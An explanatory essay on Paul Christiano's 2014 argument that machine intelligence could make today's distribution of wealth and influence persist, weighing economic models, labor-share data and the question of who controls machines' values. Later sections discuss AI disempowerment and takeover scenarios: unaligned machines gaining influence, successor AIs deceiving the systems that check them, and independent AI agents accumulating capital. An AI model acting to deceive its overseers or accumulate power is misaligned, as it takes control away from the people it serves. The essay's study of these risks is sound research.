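# Paul Christiano on machine intelligence, capital accumulation and the shift of power

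## The 2014 post and its model of how influence accumulates

*Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* is an essay about artificial intelligence and the distribution of wealth that Paul Christiano published on his blog, Rational Altruist, on May 14, 2014. That spring he was a graduate student in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Stafforini's *Paul Christiano on cause prioritization* (2014). Christiano works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human interests. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI.

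The essay starts from the claim that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on today's world. A landowner who endowed a cause in 1014 presumably changed later events in many ways, but nobody at the time could have foreseen in which direction, so the expected benefit to that cause by 2014 was close to zero. Christiano thinks AI may change this. Once machines can do the work people do, including management (he calls this "machine intelligence"), the distribution of resources around then may persist for a very long time, and so may the distribution of influence over the future.

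Christiano offers this as a forecast and disclaims any view about what sort of world would be good, though he doesn't keep to that strictly. He describes a world in which cheap machine intelligence has pushed wages below what a person needs to live on as desirable "if properly managed", and he ends by warning against assuming that machines which own much of the future would share human values. He finds the conclusion "plausible though very far from certain".

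He had already written about the underlying question in October 2013, in *Influencing the far future* for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. There he observed that most changes to society "wash out" over very long periods, because social characteristics keep shifting and either converge on one stable outcome or wander until no trace of any single push remains. A change can last only where several different outcomes would each be stable, and his examples included extinction and a lasting change in a civilization's values. On May 4, 2014, he published *We can probably influence the far future*, which appears directly before the capital essay on the front page of *Rational Altruist*. He argued that if there is a good chance that an opportunity for predictable, lasting influence will ever arise, then anything that builds up one's capacity before then, such as investing money, already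 has a predictable long-term effect. Near the end of the capital essay, Christiano refers to this piece as the "last post" and remarks that the arrival of machine intelligence would be an opportunity of this kind.

### Capital, labor and income shares

Capital means the things people use to produce other things (machines, buildings, software, data centers) and the money that can pay for them. Labor is the work people do. The labor share is the fraction of total income that workers receive for their work, and the capital share is the fraction that owners receive for what they own.

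Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) defines the labor share to include wages, benefits and employers' social contributions, plus the part of self-employed people's income that pays for their own work. Gulf News' *Workers see dramatic fall in share of global income*, citing the International Labour Organization, describes capital income as what the owners of assets such as land, machines, buildings and patents earn. Workers' share of world output was 53.0% in 2015 and 52.6% in 2025, according to the United Nations' *Reduced inequalities*.

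That leaves about 47% for everything else. Christiano's own figures imply a capital share of 30%, close to the one third that economics textbooks often assume. Part of the gap is due to accounting, because the official 47% also includes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment and some taxes, neither of which owners keep.

### The naive model

Christiano bases his argument on a model that he calls naive and "empirically untenable". Most of the resources at time *t*+1 are products of the resources that existed at time *t*. The model assumes that whoever controls the resources at time *t* also controls what they produce.

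In Christiano's model, values hold influence, rather than people. He treats people and organizations as mixtures of values that may conflict, and a value controls a resource when somebody uses the resource in its service. The influence of a set of values is the quantity of resources used to serve it. Someone who spends most of their income on personal comfort and gives the rest to forest conservation therefore counts as two holders. Ordinary selfishness counts as a value, and Christiano expects idealistic causes to hold only a small part of the total. Under this definition, a family's lasting wealth is not enough to show that its founder's values kept their influence. If the family keeps its fortune for three centuries but each generation spends it on something new, the founder's values have lost their influence even though the family has stayed rich.

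The essay contains no equations, but the model fits in one line. Suppose every holder earns the same yearly return $r$, and holder $i$ reinvests a fraction $\sigma_i$ of that return and spends the rest. Holder $i$'s share of the world's resources, $s_i$, then changes as follows:

$$s_i(t+1) = s_i(t)\,\frac{1 + r\sigma_i}{1 + r\bar\sigma(t)}$$

Here $\bar\sigma(t)$ is the average reinvested fraction, weighted by each holder's share. If everyone reinvests the same fraction, the quotient equals 1 and every share stays constant, however fast the world grows. Christiano describes the special case in which everyone reinvests everything.

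If the fractions differ, shares move toward the holders who reinvest most. Christiano calls these holders' values patient because they are directed mostly at the future and so favor investing over spending. As holders with patient values come to own nearly everything, the average fraction rises to match theirs, the quotient returns to 1, and the distribution stops changing. He calls this a "crystallization" of influence.

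To illustrate the speed with invented numbers, suppose one holder has 1% of the world's resources and reinvests all of a 5% return, while everyone else reinvests four fifths of theirs. The holder's resources grow by 5% a year and everyone else's by 4%, so the ratio between them rises by a factor of 1.05/1.04, or just under 1%, each year. After a century the holder's share is still only about 2.6%. It reaches one half after about 480 years and 99% after another 480. Everyone else still gets 4% richer each year, though their share shrinks. The timescale depends heavily on the gap in saving: if everyone else reinvested nine tenths, the holder would take about 960 years to reach one half.

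Economists call this drift the Ramsey conjecture, after Frank Ramsey, who proposed in 1928 that the most patient households would end up with all the wealth. In the standard version, everyone else ends up owning no capital and living on wages. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, studied a growth model in which new people keep arriving with no wealth. They proved that in the long run the most patient may own all the capital, but less patient people may also hold some of it. Public debt, a tax on labor income or a subsidy to capital can each move the economy away from the outcome where the most patient own everything. So even in theory, the endpoint of Christiano's model depends on who enters the economy and on what governments do.

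Christiano takes up another objection, that some of what owners' resources produce always leaks away to no one or to other people. He replies that if the leak is a real loss, it lowers the growth rate without changing anyone's share. A world that grows 2% a year and loses 1% of everything to accidents grows 1%. If the leak instead benefits bystanders, then being a bystander is profitable, and an owner with x% of the world's resources can own x% of the bystanders too. This second reply works only if the bystanders are machines, because nobody can own people. Christiano also gives that as the reason the model fits the present so badly.

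### Why the model fails today

If the model were right, patient investors would have taken over long ago. *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* quotes the economist Robin Hanson's calculation that money invested at 2% a year for 12,000 years multiplies by about 10^100, even after allowing for only a one-in-a-thousand chance that anyone is there to receive it. Yet the world doesn't save nearly all of its income, and long-term interests don't dominate its economy. Christiano attributes most of the mismatch to the fact that people are the world's most important resource, and no amount of control over the world today gives anyone control over the next generation. He gives four reasons.

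Children do not reliably inherit values. If 1% of people hold some set of values now, nothing guarantees that 1% of the next generation will, because human nature and the accidents of individual lives shape people as much as their elders do. Values also shift within a single life. Christiano suggests that society approaches, over time, an equilibrium nearly independent of what any one generation decided. He offers no evidence for this, and it seems too strong, because more than half of the people alive today belong to religions that are over a thousand years old. But a donor of 1014 would probably not recognize much of what those religions' followers now do with their money, which is what matters in the model.

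Wages are the second obstacle. Someone who owns 1% of the world's capital collects only about 0.3% of world product, because most of the product goes to workers. Christiano concludes that such an owner's influence "will decay" without a similar share of all wages. Of the four reasons, this is the only one that simple arithmetic can test. Suppose that everyone saves the same fraction of income, the world's capital grows 3% a year, and nothing wears out. Workers add to their capital by saving from wages, but an owner who earns no wages can save only from capital income, so the owner's holdings grow at 0.3 times the general rate, or 0.9% a year. That is 2.1 percentage points slower than the world's capital, so the owner's share falls from 1% to 0.5% in about 33 years. If capital receives 47% of income instead of 30%, the fall takes about 44 years.

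But an owner can hold their share constant by saving 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times the average fraction of income. If people on average save 24% of their income, the owner has to save 80%, which is austere but possible for someone very rich. The decay is unavoidable only if the average saving rate exceeds the capital share, which means that capital as a whole grows faster than the rate of return on it. *Long Legacies And Fights In An Uncaring Universe*, from Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, states that the opposite has long been true, with investment returns above growth rates. So whether the owner's share "will decay", as Christiano puts it, depends on how much the owner spends. Wages slow patient owners down a good deal, but they can't by themselves explain why such owners have not taken over.

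Third, Christiano argues that even an owner who did collect 1% of world product would probably face aggressive taxes or outright seizure. World product now exceeds $100 trillion a year, so an income of 1% would be more than $1 trillion, and no private fortune has ever been large enough to show how governments would respond to that. If anything, the evidence on existing fortunes counts against his prediction, since the *World Inequality Report 2026* describes wealth inequality as extreme and rising. However, rising inequality does not show that the same fortunes persist, because new owners can replace old ones at the top, and it is even weaker evidence about whether the same values persist.

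Owners also die. To keep a fortune working for the same goals, they have to appoint managers, and managers who share an owner's values exactly are hard to find, so the purpose drifts a little at each handover. Christiano puts no number on the drift, but even a small amount adds up. If every handover preserved nine tenths of the original purpose, and one took place every thirty years, about 3% of it would remain after a thousand years. High saving doesn't prevent this, because an endowment can grow faster than the world economy for centuries and still end up serving goals its founder never held. The unreliable inheritance of values, among children and managers alike, therefore probably explains more of the washing out of medieval wealth than wages or taxes do.

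Christiano regards all this as a quirk of biology. He considers human beings among the most powerful technologies on Earth, but they are products of evolution, and people barely understand or control how they work. People will probably understand and control the technologies they design far better. Machine intelligence would therefore reverse all four reasons. Owners could "probably, eventually" set the values of new machines directly, so the 1% of machines with given values would produce 1% of the next generation, with the same values. Someone with 1% of the world's resources would own about 1% of the machines and collect 1% of what used to be wages. Machines that argue as persuasively as people might win political representation, in which case there would be no particular reason for redistribution to work against their values. And an owner could leave a fortune to a machine manager with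 exactly the owner's values, which, once technology had stabilized, could stay in place indefinitely or be succeeded by copies of itself. Christiano also worries, beyond what follows from the naive model, that before shares settle, the transition might move a large part of them to machines whose values are alien to everyone alive.

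## Would owners of capital collect what workers now earn?

To answer the wage obstacle, Christiano supposes that cheap machine intelligence has driven human wages below subsistence. People would then matter to the economy only as owners who make decisions. Someone with 1% of the world's resources would also receive, through their machines, about 1% of what the world pays for labor, raising their income from 0.3% to 1% of world product.

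Christiano (2014) predicted in *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, posted on August 23, three months after the capital essay, that human wages would fall, "probably very far". He called this the most robust of the post's three predictions. The others were much faster growth and a future that human values no longer shape alone. He argued that machines will eventually do everything a person can do equally well, and that only a large coordinated effort could then stop employers from using them. He expected most people not to work at all and, if things go well, to stay rich mainly because they own some of the machines.

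Christiano did not expect this soon, though he gave no dates. He expected automation to lower wages for many workers while raising them for those whose work was still needed, a group that would shrink until nobody was left in it. Carriages similarly made horses more useful before cars replaced them. In a comment on *Will Narrow AI Seriously Affect Long-Term Employment?*, a page on the discussion site Arbital, he wrote that automation will raise capital's share of income in the long run, but that theory is "agnostic" about how much of the rise comes when.

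### Hanson's growth model

Christiano noted that the wage prediction was not new and pointed to Robin Hanson, who had already built a formal model of it in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Output $Y$ depends on labor $L$, ordinary computers $M$, all other capital $K$ and the general level of technology $A$:

$$Y = A L^{\alpha} K^{\beta} M^{\gamma}, \qquad L = H + U$$

Here $H$ is human labor and $U$ is the labor of machines intelligent enough to replace people. As long as computers are expensive, nobody builds such machines. Ordinary computers make human work more productive, and wages rise in proportion to output per person. Eventually computers become so cheap that a machine doing a person's job earns as much as an ordinary computer of the same price. Investors then build machine workers in large numbers, and wages fall with the price of computers.

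In Hanson's numerical example, computer prices halve every two years, and world product grows 4.3% a year before the switch and 45% a year after it. At those rates, ten years after the switch, human wages are 1/32 of what they were and people do about 1/2,500 of the world's labor. Human and machine labor together still earn at least a quarter of world product, but nearly all of that goes to repay the people who financed the machines. Hanson's model thus expresses Christiano's premise in algebra. Human incomes can still rise quickly in the model if people keep a fixed fraction of the capital.

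Hanson also tried a variant in which customers insist on humans for some services. If those jobs keep 5% of world product, wages again rise with output, and the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

### Labor share and wages

A falling labor share and falling wages are different things, and people often run them together. What happens to the share as owners accumulate machines depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily capital can replace labor in production. Economists often assume that it is constant:

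$$Y = \left[aK^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\varepsilon - 1}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity, $L$ is now human labor only, and $a$ sets how much weight capital has. If firms pay for each input what one more unit of it adds to output, then

$$\frac{\text{capital share}}{\text{labor share}} = \frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{(\varepsilon-1)/\varepsilon}$$

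Suppose capital starts with 30% of income, so the ratio of capital income to labor income is 3 to 7, and capital per worker then grows 100-fold. With an elasticity of 2, the exponent is 1/2, so the ratio grows 10-fold to 30 to 7 and the capital share rises to 81%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio shrinks 100-fold and the capital share falls to 0.4%.

| | Start | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 0.5 |
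|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share | 30% | 81% | 0.4% |
| Output per worker | 1 | 13.7 | 1.4 |
| Wage | 1 | 3.7 | 2.0 |

Wages rise in both cases, and they rise more in the case where labor's share of output collapses, because output is so much larger there that even a much smaller share of it is worth more.

Christiano's conclusion depends on labor's share of income, which determines how quickly an owner who earns no wages and saves at the average rate comes to hold a smaller fraction of the world's capital. If labor receives a fraction $\lambda$ of income, the owner's fraction halves each time the capital stock has doubled $1/\lambda$ times. At 3% growth, a fall in labor's share from 70% to 19% lengthens the halving time from 33 years to about 120, still far short of the very long persistence Christiano has in mind. With a labor share of 1%, halving takes 100 doublings, which is 2,300 years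 at 3% growth but only 150 years if the economy doubles every 18 months, as in Hanson's example. Christiano's conclusion therefore requires capital's share of income to approach 100%, unless owners make up the difference by saving more than average.

Wages below subsistence would bring the capital share close to 100%. If eight billion people each earned $1,000 a year, their wages would total $8 trillion, at most 8% of today's world product and less than 1% once the economy has grown tenfold. But the capital share can also approach 100% while wages rise for centuries, as long as output rises faster, so Christiano's conclusion doesn't depend on his claim about subsistence.

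### What would push wages down

In the function above, more capital always means higher wages, so a fall has to come from somewhere else. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, looks for the cause in scarcity. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Matthew Barnett defines as technology that can substitute for human workers in all tasks. He treats such machines as additional workers in an economy that also needs land:

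$$Y = A L^{a} K^{b} W^{c}, \qquad a + b + c = 1$$

$W$ is land and anything else that investment can't produce more of, $L$ includes the machines, and the wage is $aY/L$. To compare the effects of different shortages, suppose the exponents are 0.65 for labor, 0.30 for capital and 0.05 for $W$ (illustrative numbers, not Barnett's). If labor grows 1,000-fold while factories, roads and power lines stay as they are, the wage falls by 91%. If those also grow 1,000-fold, so that only land is scarce, it falls by 29%. Better technology can offset the fall if it raises productivity 11-fold in the first case or 1.4-fold in the second.

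The more damaging shortage is probably temporary, since machines can also build factories. Barnett therefore rests his long-run case on land and energy, and on the fact that technology can't improve forever. Even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years. Land is only a weak constraint at present, since natural resources receive only about 5% of world income, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. For land to push wages below subsistence, its share of income would have to rise a great deal as machines multiply. Trammell and Patel expect that it will, but only once solar panels and robot factories fill the world.

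How low wages can fall also depends on what a worker needs to keep working. In an economy of humans, if wages fall below subsistence, people die until labor is scarce enough for wages to recover. A machine needs only hardware and energy. If these cost less than feeding a person, the number of machines can keep growing even when wages are too low for people to survive. Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in some task, meaning that they give up less other output by doing it than a machine would. Barnett agrees, but points out that this guarantees people a job at some wage, not a wage that buys enough food.

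Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) reaches a related limit. In his model, wages converge to what the computing power needed to do the same work could earn elsewhere. How low this limit is depends on how scarce computing power remains.

Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 before 2045 and 2 in 3 before 2125. These are personal guesses, though they already allow for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer human workers. They cover only wages, not other income. In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil predict that wages will collapse under full automation but that most people will live far better, on investments and other income. They published it through Mechanize, a company that works on automating labor, so they have a stake in the prediction that people will live better.

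### The dispute over *Capital in the 22nd Century*

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth concentrates without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past because the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor has been below 1. When it is below 1, capital accumulation corrects itself, much as well owners in a desert who keep digging eventually make water almost worthless. The evidence for an elasticity below 1 is fairly strong. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor in the United States. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labor, which suggests that labor is the bottleneck.

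Trammell and Patel expect the elasticity to rise above 1 and the capital share to go to 100% once robots and computers can make everything people want to buy, or a close enough substitute. They then reach nearly the same conclusion as Christiano, that without strong redistribution almost everything ends up with the biggest savers among those who were richest at the transition, or among their heirs. The fortunes must also survive wars and heirs who squander them. Trammell and Patel add a condition that the naive model leaves out: investors also need the right appetite for risk. Over a long enough time, wealth goes to those who invest roughly so as to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, because more cautious investors' fortunes grow too slowly and bolder investors go broke.

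Owning 1% of the world's resources may not mean owning 1% of its machines. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots or running data centers. They own 1% of the public stock held by households, while the richest 1% own 54%. Many of the fastest-growing AI companies are private and closed to small investors. Christiano's "about 1%" therefore applies much better to people with large, diversified fortunes than to people whose main asset is a family home.

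As a remedy, Trammell and Patel propose a global and highly progressive tax on capital, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances. It has to be global because capital can move to countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with the lower tax. That country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade at a 5% return, or after a year at a 100% return. They concede that the tax would slow growth, which in an automated economy depends on saving. In a note added in January 2026, they describe an alternative that would not slow growth, a flat tax on consumption that the government pays out equally to everyone, though capital would still end up fully concentrated.

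The economist Brian Albrecht replied within weeks in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He accepts that capital's share may rise, perhaps to 70% or 80%, but denies that an elasticity above 1 is enough to take it to 100%. For that, capital must also keep growing forever, and people add to it only while the return covers depreciation plus what savers demand for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, the return has to stay above 33% however much capital there is.

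In the earlier example, suppose capital earns 10% a year before depreciation, 5% of it wears out each year, and savers want a 3% return after depreciation. With an elasticity of 2, the return before depreciation falls to the required 8% when capital per worker has only doubled. Accumulation stops there, far short of the 100-fold increase, with a capital share of about 37%.

But this holds the quality and cost of machines fixed, as Albrecht's benchmark does, and machines become obsolete because newer ones are better or cheaper. Computers in Hanson's example lose 29% of their value each year, almost exactly Albrecht's figure, yet their number still grows explosively because the same fall in price means each dollar buys more of them. Obsolescence is therefore a weaker objection than it looks. Limits on land and energy, which Albrecht mentions only in passing, are more likely to stop the process.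 He also describes another way capital's share could reach 100%, in which capital and labor are perfect substitutes and labor becomes worthless. In the function above, however, perfect substitution leaves the wage constant, and labor's share approaches zero only if capital keeps growing.

His objection to the tax is more persuasive, at least for a while. If savers insist on a fixed after-tax return, they respond to the tax by saving less until capital is scarce enough to earn that return again. Workers then have less capital to work with and earn less, and the loss is larger the more easily machines replace them. A global tax stops owners from moving their capital abroad but not from consuming it. So while most people live on wages, they could pay much of the tax through lower wages. Near the endpoint that Trammell and Patel describe, people have hardly any wages left to lose, and payments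 from the tax could easily be worth more to them than the wages they lose.

### Demand for human services

Even if machines could do every job, customers might still want people for some of them. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, a professor of economics at the University of Chicago who directs research on AGI economics at Google DeepMind, uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that are worth more because a person provides them, such as teaching, nursing and therapy. He expects automation to make ordinary goods cheap and people richer, and richer people to spend more of their income on human services. His precedent is farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today, because people who could afford enough food spent the rest of their money on other things. He concludes that labor's share of income may shrink but will not go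 to zero.

Imas and his coauthors tested part of this by having people bid on art prints. Being one of a kind added 44% to the value of a print made by a human and 21% to one made by AI. This is some evidence that people prefer human work, but art is where one would most expect that preference. When Patel interviewed Imas and Trammell in June 2026, Imas said that economists lack the data to tell which jobs customers would pay extra to keep human.

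In the interview Trammell imagined a medieval Mongolian economist making Imas's argument, predicting that people would soon have enough horses, yogurt and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and the share they spend on singers stayed negligible. Trammell's central prediction is that automated goods will follow the same pattern, "though it could go either way". The evidence from computing is mixed. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen. But Patel pointed out that an H100, an AI chip, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, because better models have made computing more valuable.

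Trammell also argued that some people never tire of what capital can buy, for instance because they want to explore the universe. They want less from human workers and save more than people who would rather pay for a human therapist, so in the long run they would own most of the wealth, and their spending would determine how income divides between capital and labor. Imas answered that if people do tire of what machines make, returns on capital will fall and the rich will have more reason to consume. But human services would have to keep a large part of total income to overturn Christiano's conclusion. If they kept 5%, an owner without wages could still keep their share of total wealth by saving about 1.05 times the average fraction of income.

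### Labor shares and employment in 2026

Labor's share of income in the United States is at a record low. The official figure for the second quarter of 2026 was 52.8%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Nordqvist (2026), in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, reported that the first estimate, 52.9%, was already the lowest in a series that begins in 1947. On a broader measure, pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

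Most of the decline probably has little to do with recent AI. Haver Analytics, using a measure that leaves out taxes on production and imports, found that labor's share fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, and that the further fall many people expect from AI had not happened by the first quarter of 2026. The new lows came after that quarter. But a lower share can also result from market power or a changing mix of industries, so we can't infer the elasticity of substitution from it. In Patel's interview, Imas mentioned research that finds no long-run decline when the accounting rules are held constant.

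Employment data show more clearly where AI may be replacing people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records of millions of American workers through June 2026 and found no widespread job loss. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones, leaving the exposed group 19% behind. That difference was 15% a year earlier, according to their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising where AI mostly assists workers.

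Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. The gap persists when they exclude technology firms but shrinks when they account for education. It is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. According to SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

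So far the adjustment has shown up in jobs and not in base pay. That is consistent with the views of Christiano and Hanson, who both expect machines to raise many people's wages for a long time before they lower everyone's, and it fits Imas's forecast equally well. A more direct sign of full substitution would be a product that needs no human labor anywhere in its supply chain, including to make the machines that make it. Trammell told Patel that nothing has yet been completely automated in this sense. Even for American computers and electronics, capital's share along the whole supply chain is about 50% and has been very stable.

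## Would the owners keep control of what they own?

An owner could collect everything that workers now earn and still lose influence, because wealth gives its owner influence only while the machines, and whoever manages them, keep working toward the owner's goals.

### Who sets a machine's values

Christiano expected that owners would eventually determine their machines' values directly. So far, AI developers have mostly chosen those values, rather than shareholders or the customers who rent the models. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026; lead authors Askell and Carlsmith), which describes the values and behavior the company wants them to have. According to Rozenshtein's *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (2026), the constitution gives the most authority to Anthropic's official decision-making processes, then to the businesses that build products on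 Claude, and then to the people who use those products.

Shareholders have little more say. Under Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public, buyers get one vote per share, but a single share of another class gives seven people 50.1% of the voting power (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). A separate trust elects most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Someone who bought 1% of the company would own 1% of its future profits but have essentially no influence on Claude's values.

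None of this refutes Christiano, whose premise was about what owners will eventually be able to do. If Anthropic counts as the owner of Claude, current practice fits that premise, since Anthropic tries to choose Claude's values. But then only a handful of companies would count as owners. Christiano's arithmetic, in which a person with 1% of the world's resources gets 1% of its machines, with the values that person wants, wouldn't apply to someone with a diversified fortune.

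Writing down a model's values also doesn't ensure that the model has them. Anthropic warns in the constitution that training is difficult and that Claude's behavior might not always match the document's ideals. If the developer notices a flaw, it can correct it in the next model, but otherwise the flaw may pass to every copy.

### Machine managers and succession

Christiano's answer to the problem of mortal owners and unreliable managers was a machine that shares its owner's values exactly and can stay in charge indefinitely. Approximate agreement would not be enough, because small losses compound. If control changes hands every thirty years, each handover must preserve about 99.7% of a fortune's purpose for nine tenths of it to survive a thousand years, and about 99.9997% for nine tenths to survive a million. No human institution is nearly that reliable, but software can be copied without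 error.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, argue that AGI would make this kind of persistence technologically feasible. They think AGI-based institutions could, with high probability, competently pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how an institution could do this by storing copies of the original machine in several places, letting its successors learn and change, and reloading the original from time to time to check that the successors still hold to its goals.

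This procedure preserves the first machine's values, which may differ from its owner's. That machine would also have to judge successors that may be much more capable than it is and might be able to deceive it.

A more immediate difficulty is that Christiano's permanent manager arrives only once technology has stabilized. Until then, owners have to keep replacing their managers with better ones or accept lower returns than their rivals. Suppose an owner switches to a new model every six months and each switch preserves 99% of the owner's purpose. After fifty years, or 100 switches, about 37% would remain. Machine managers could therefore make values drift faster during the transition than human managers do, even if they stop the drift afterwards.

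Managers can also keep some of the profits for themselves. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* applies economists' work on delegation, which finds that agents can extract more from their employers when their tasks are complex and hard to monitor. But AIs are easy to copy, so an owner could have several otherwise identical agents compete for the job and choose the one with the smallest incentive problem. That would limit what any one agent demands, but it would offer little protection if the bidders were all copies of one model with a hidden flaw.

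### Random losses and new forms of capital

Christiano dismissed random losses because, he argued, an owner can also own a proportional share of the bystanders who gain from them. This works only if the owner can buy a share of everything that might gain, and if a small share earns the same rate of return as a large one.

Small differences in returns compound. If large fortunes earn 6% a year and a small one earns 5%, and both reinvest everything, the small one halves relative to the large ones about every 73 years. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarizes an argument that such differences will disappear after full automation, because everyone will have about equally good AI investment advisers. But good advice doesn't help much if the best investments aren't for sale. Owners who spread their money more widely also have less say over any particular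 machine. Someone with 1% of every AI company doesn't set the values of any of them, and would have to use the dividends to buy machines they control.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* that owners can't own a share of everything. He compares humanity to the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. Within 100 to 200 years the aristocracy had become a minor force, in many countries without violence. Aristocrats still collected rent on their land, but most of the growth was in factories, canals and railways, and most of it went to newcomers.

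This can happen without anyone losing money. Suppose landowners start with 80% of a country's capital and their holdings grow 1% a year, while industrial capital grows 4%. After a century the landowners are 2.7 times as rich as before, but their share has fallen to 18%.

Landowners could have sold land and bought into industry, and some did. Millidge doubts that the whole class could have moved enough of its wealth this way. Many industrialists began with a small loan for one factory or mine and used the profits to expand, so outsiders had little chance to buy in. Even now, index funds track established companies, and nobody can buy a stake in every startup.

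Millidge adds that owners of capital can rarely charge each user what the capital is worth to that user. A feudal landlord could take nearly the whole surplus from a farm because yields were predictable and tenants were much alike. But a landlord could not predict what a factory on the same land would earn, so the industrialist paid roughly the market rent and kept the rest. Millidge expects independent AI agents to build up their own capital in this way, even if humans start out owning everything.

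New value that goes to newcomers dilutes the original owners' share just as wages do, so if newcomers got only 1% of it, the effect would take a very long time to matter. But Millidge guesses that incumbents today capture less than half of new value. If they captured exactly half, their share would halve each time the economy doubled twice, which takes 47 years at 3% annual growth and three years if the economy doubles every 18 months.

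Some readers of Millidge's essay objected that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average. Others answered that this counts only the families that survived. The evidence on business fortunes is also mixed. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Societies (2025) note that August Oetker's baking powder had made him one of the richest Germans by 1912, and that his descendants are still on the rich list. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found that half the heirs of earlier billionaires were still on a Forbes list of 400, though none of the families remained in the top ten. Both findings are compatible with Millidge's argument, which concerns shares of the economy, because an heir can live very well even as the family's share shrinks.

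Another reader made a stronger objection. If people learn to build AI that is both aligned and competitive, the newcomers will be working for the existing owners, as if aristocrats with X% of the capital had also had X% of the industrialists and workers working to enrich them. This is the same as Christiano's reply about owning the bystanders, and it seems right about humanity's total share. It gives less assurance to any single owner, because one person's machines may develop the next major industry while another's are still managing farmland.

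### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano returned to these questions five years later in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources and AI systems with other goals control 1%. He asks whether humans can expect to keep 99% of the influence over the long-run future. They can if, for any strategy the AI systems could use to influence the future, a group of humans with similar resources has a matching strategy that gains about as much "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for, which matters because people don't yet know what they want in the long run.

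This generalizes the naive model, because an unaligned AI can now take any action, not only reinvest, and humans can still do the equivalent.

The argument comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In her setup, *n* players each choose an action and then divide a fixed total of 1 under rules that treat them all alike. She proves that if a coalition knows the other side's strategy, then for any whole number *k* above 1,

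$$\frac{\text{coalition members}}{n} \ge \frac{k-1}{k} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{expected share} \ge \frac{k-1}{k}$$

If *k* = 100 and humans are 99 of every 100 players, they can divide into 99 groups, each as large as the AI's, and each group can independently use the AI's strategy. Since the rules apply equally to all 100 groups, each expects 1/100 of the total, so the humans together expect 99/100.

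The theorem protects only majorities. Taylor also describes a symmetric game in which a majority takes nearly everything. The players who choose the most popular action split the whole prize. If a majority secretly agrees on one of 1,000 actions at random, an outsider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching it. Christiano acknowledges that a minority can't always copy a majority's strategies, although a majority can copy a minority's. The 2014 essay, however, was about an owner with 1% of the world's resources, and Taylor's result gives that owner no guarantee, even in a symmetric game.

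Taylor also points out that the best way to gain resources depends on where one is and what one already has, so it isn't obvious what copying a strategy would mean.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and he considers AI alignment the most important. If every sufficiently smart AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would help only people who wanted paperclips. The 2014 essay avoided this problem by assuming that owners could set their machines' values.

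In 2014, Christiano gave value drift between generations as a main reason why fortunes don't keep their influence. In 2019 he called it the most obvious way that strategy-stealing has failed historically, but he mostly accepted it, at least among humans. His own values are the product of many generations giving way to the next, so he was inclined to "pay it forward". He also saw a good chance that machines would make most decisions within 60 years, which would make handing over to a new generation optional.

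Owners could lose control through persuasion even if their machines are perfectly loyal. If an AI's goal is whatever its owner wants, a rival can redirect the AI by changing the owner's mind. The owner could avoid this by cutting off most contact with other people, but few would accept that. Some values may also be easier to argue for than others. Supporters of a simple ideology could then win converts by methods that people with subtler values can't copy.

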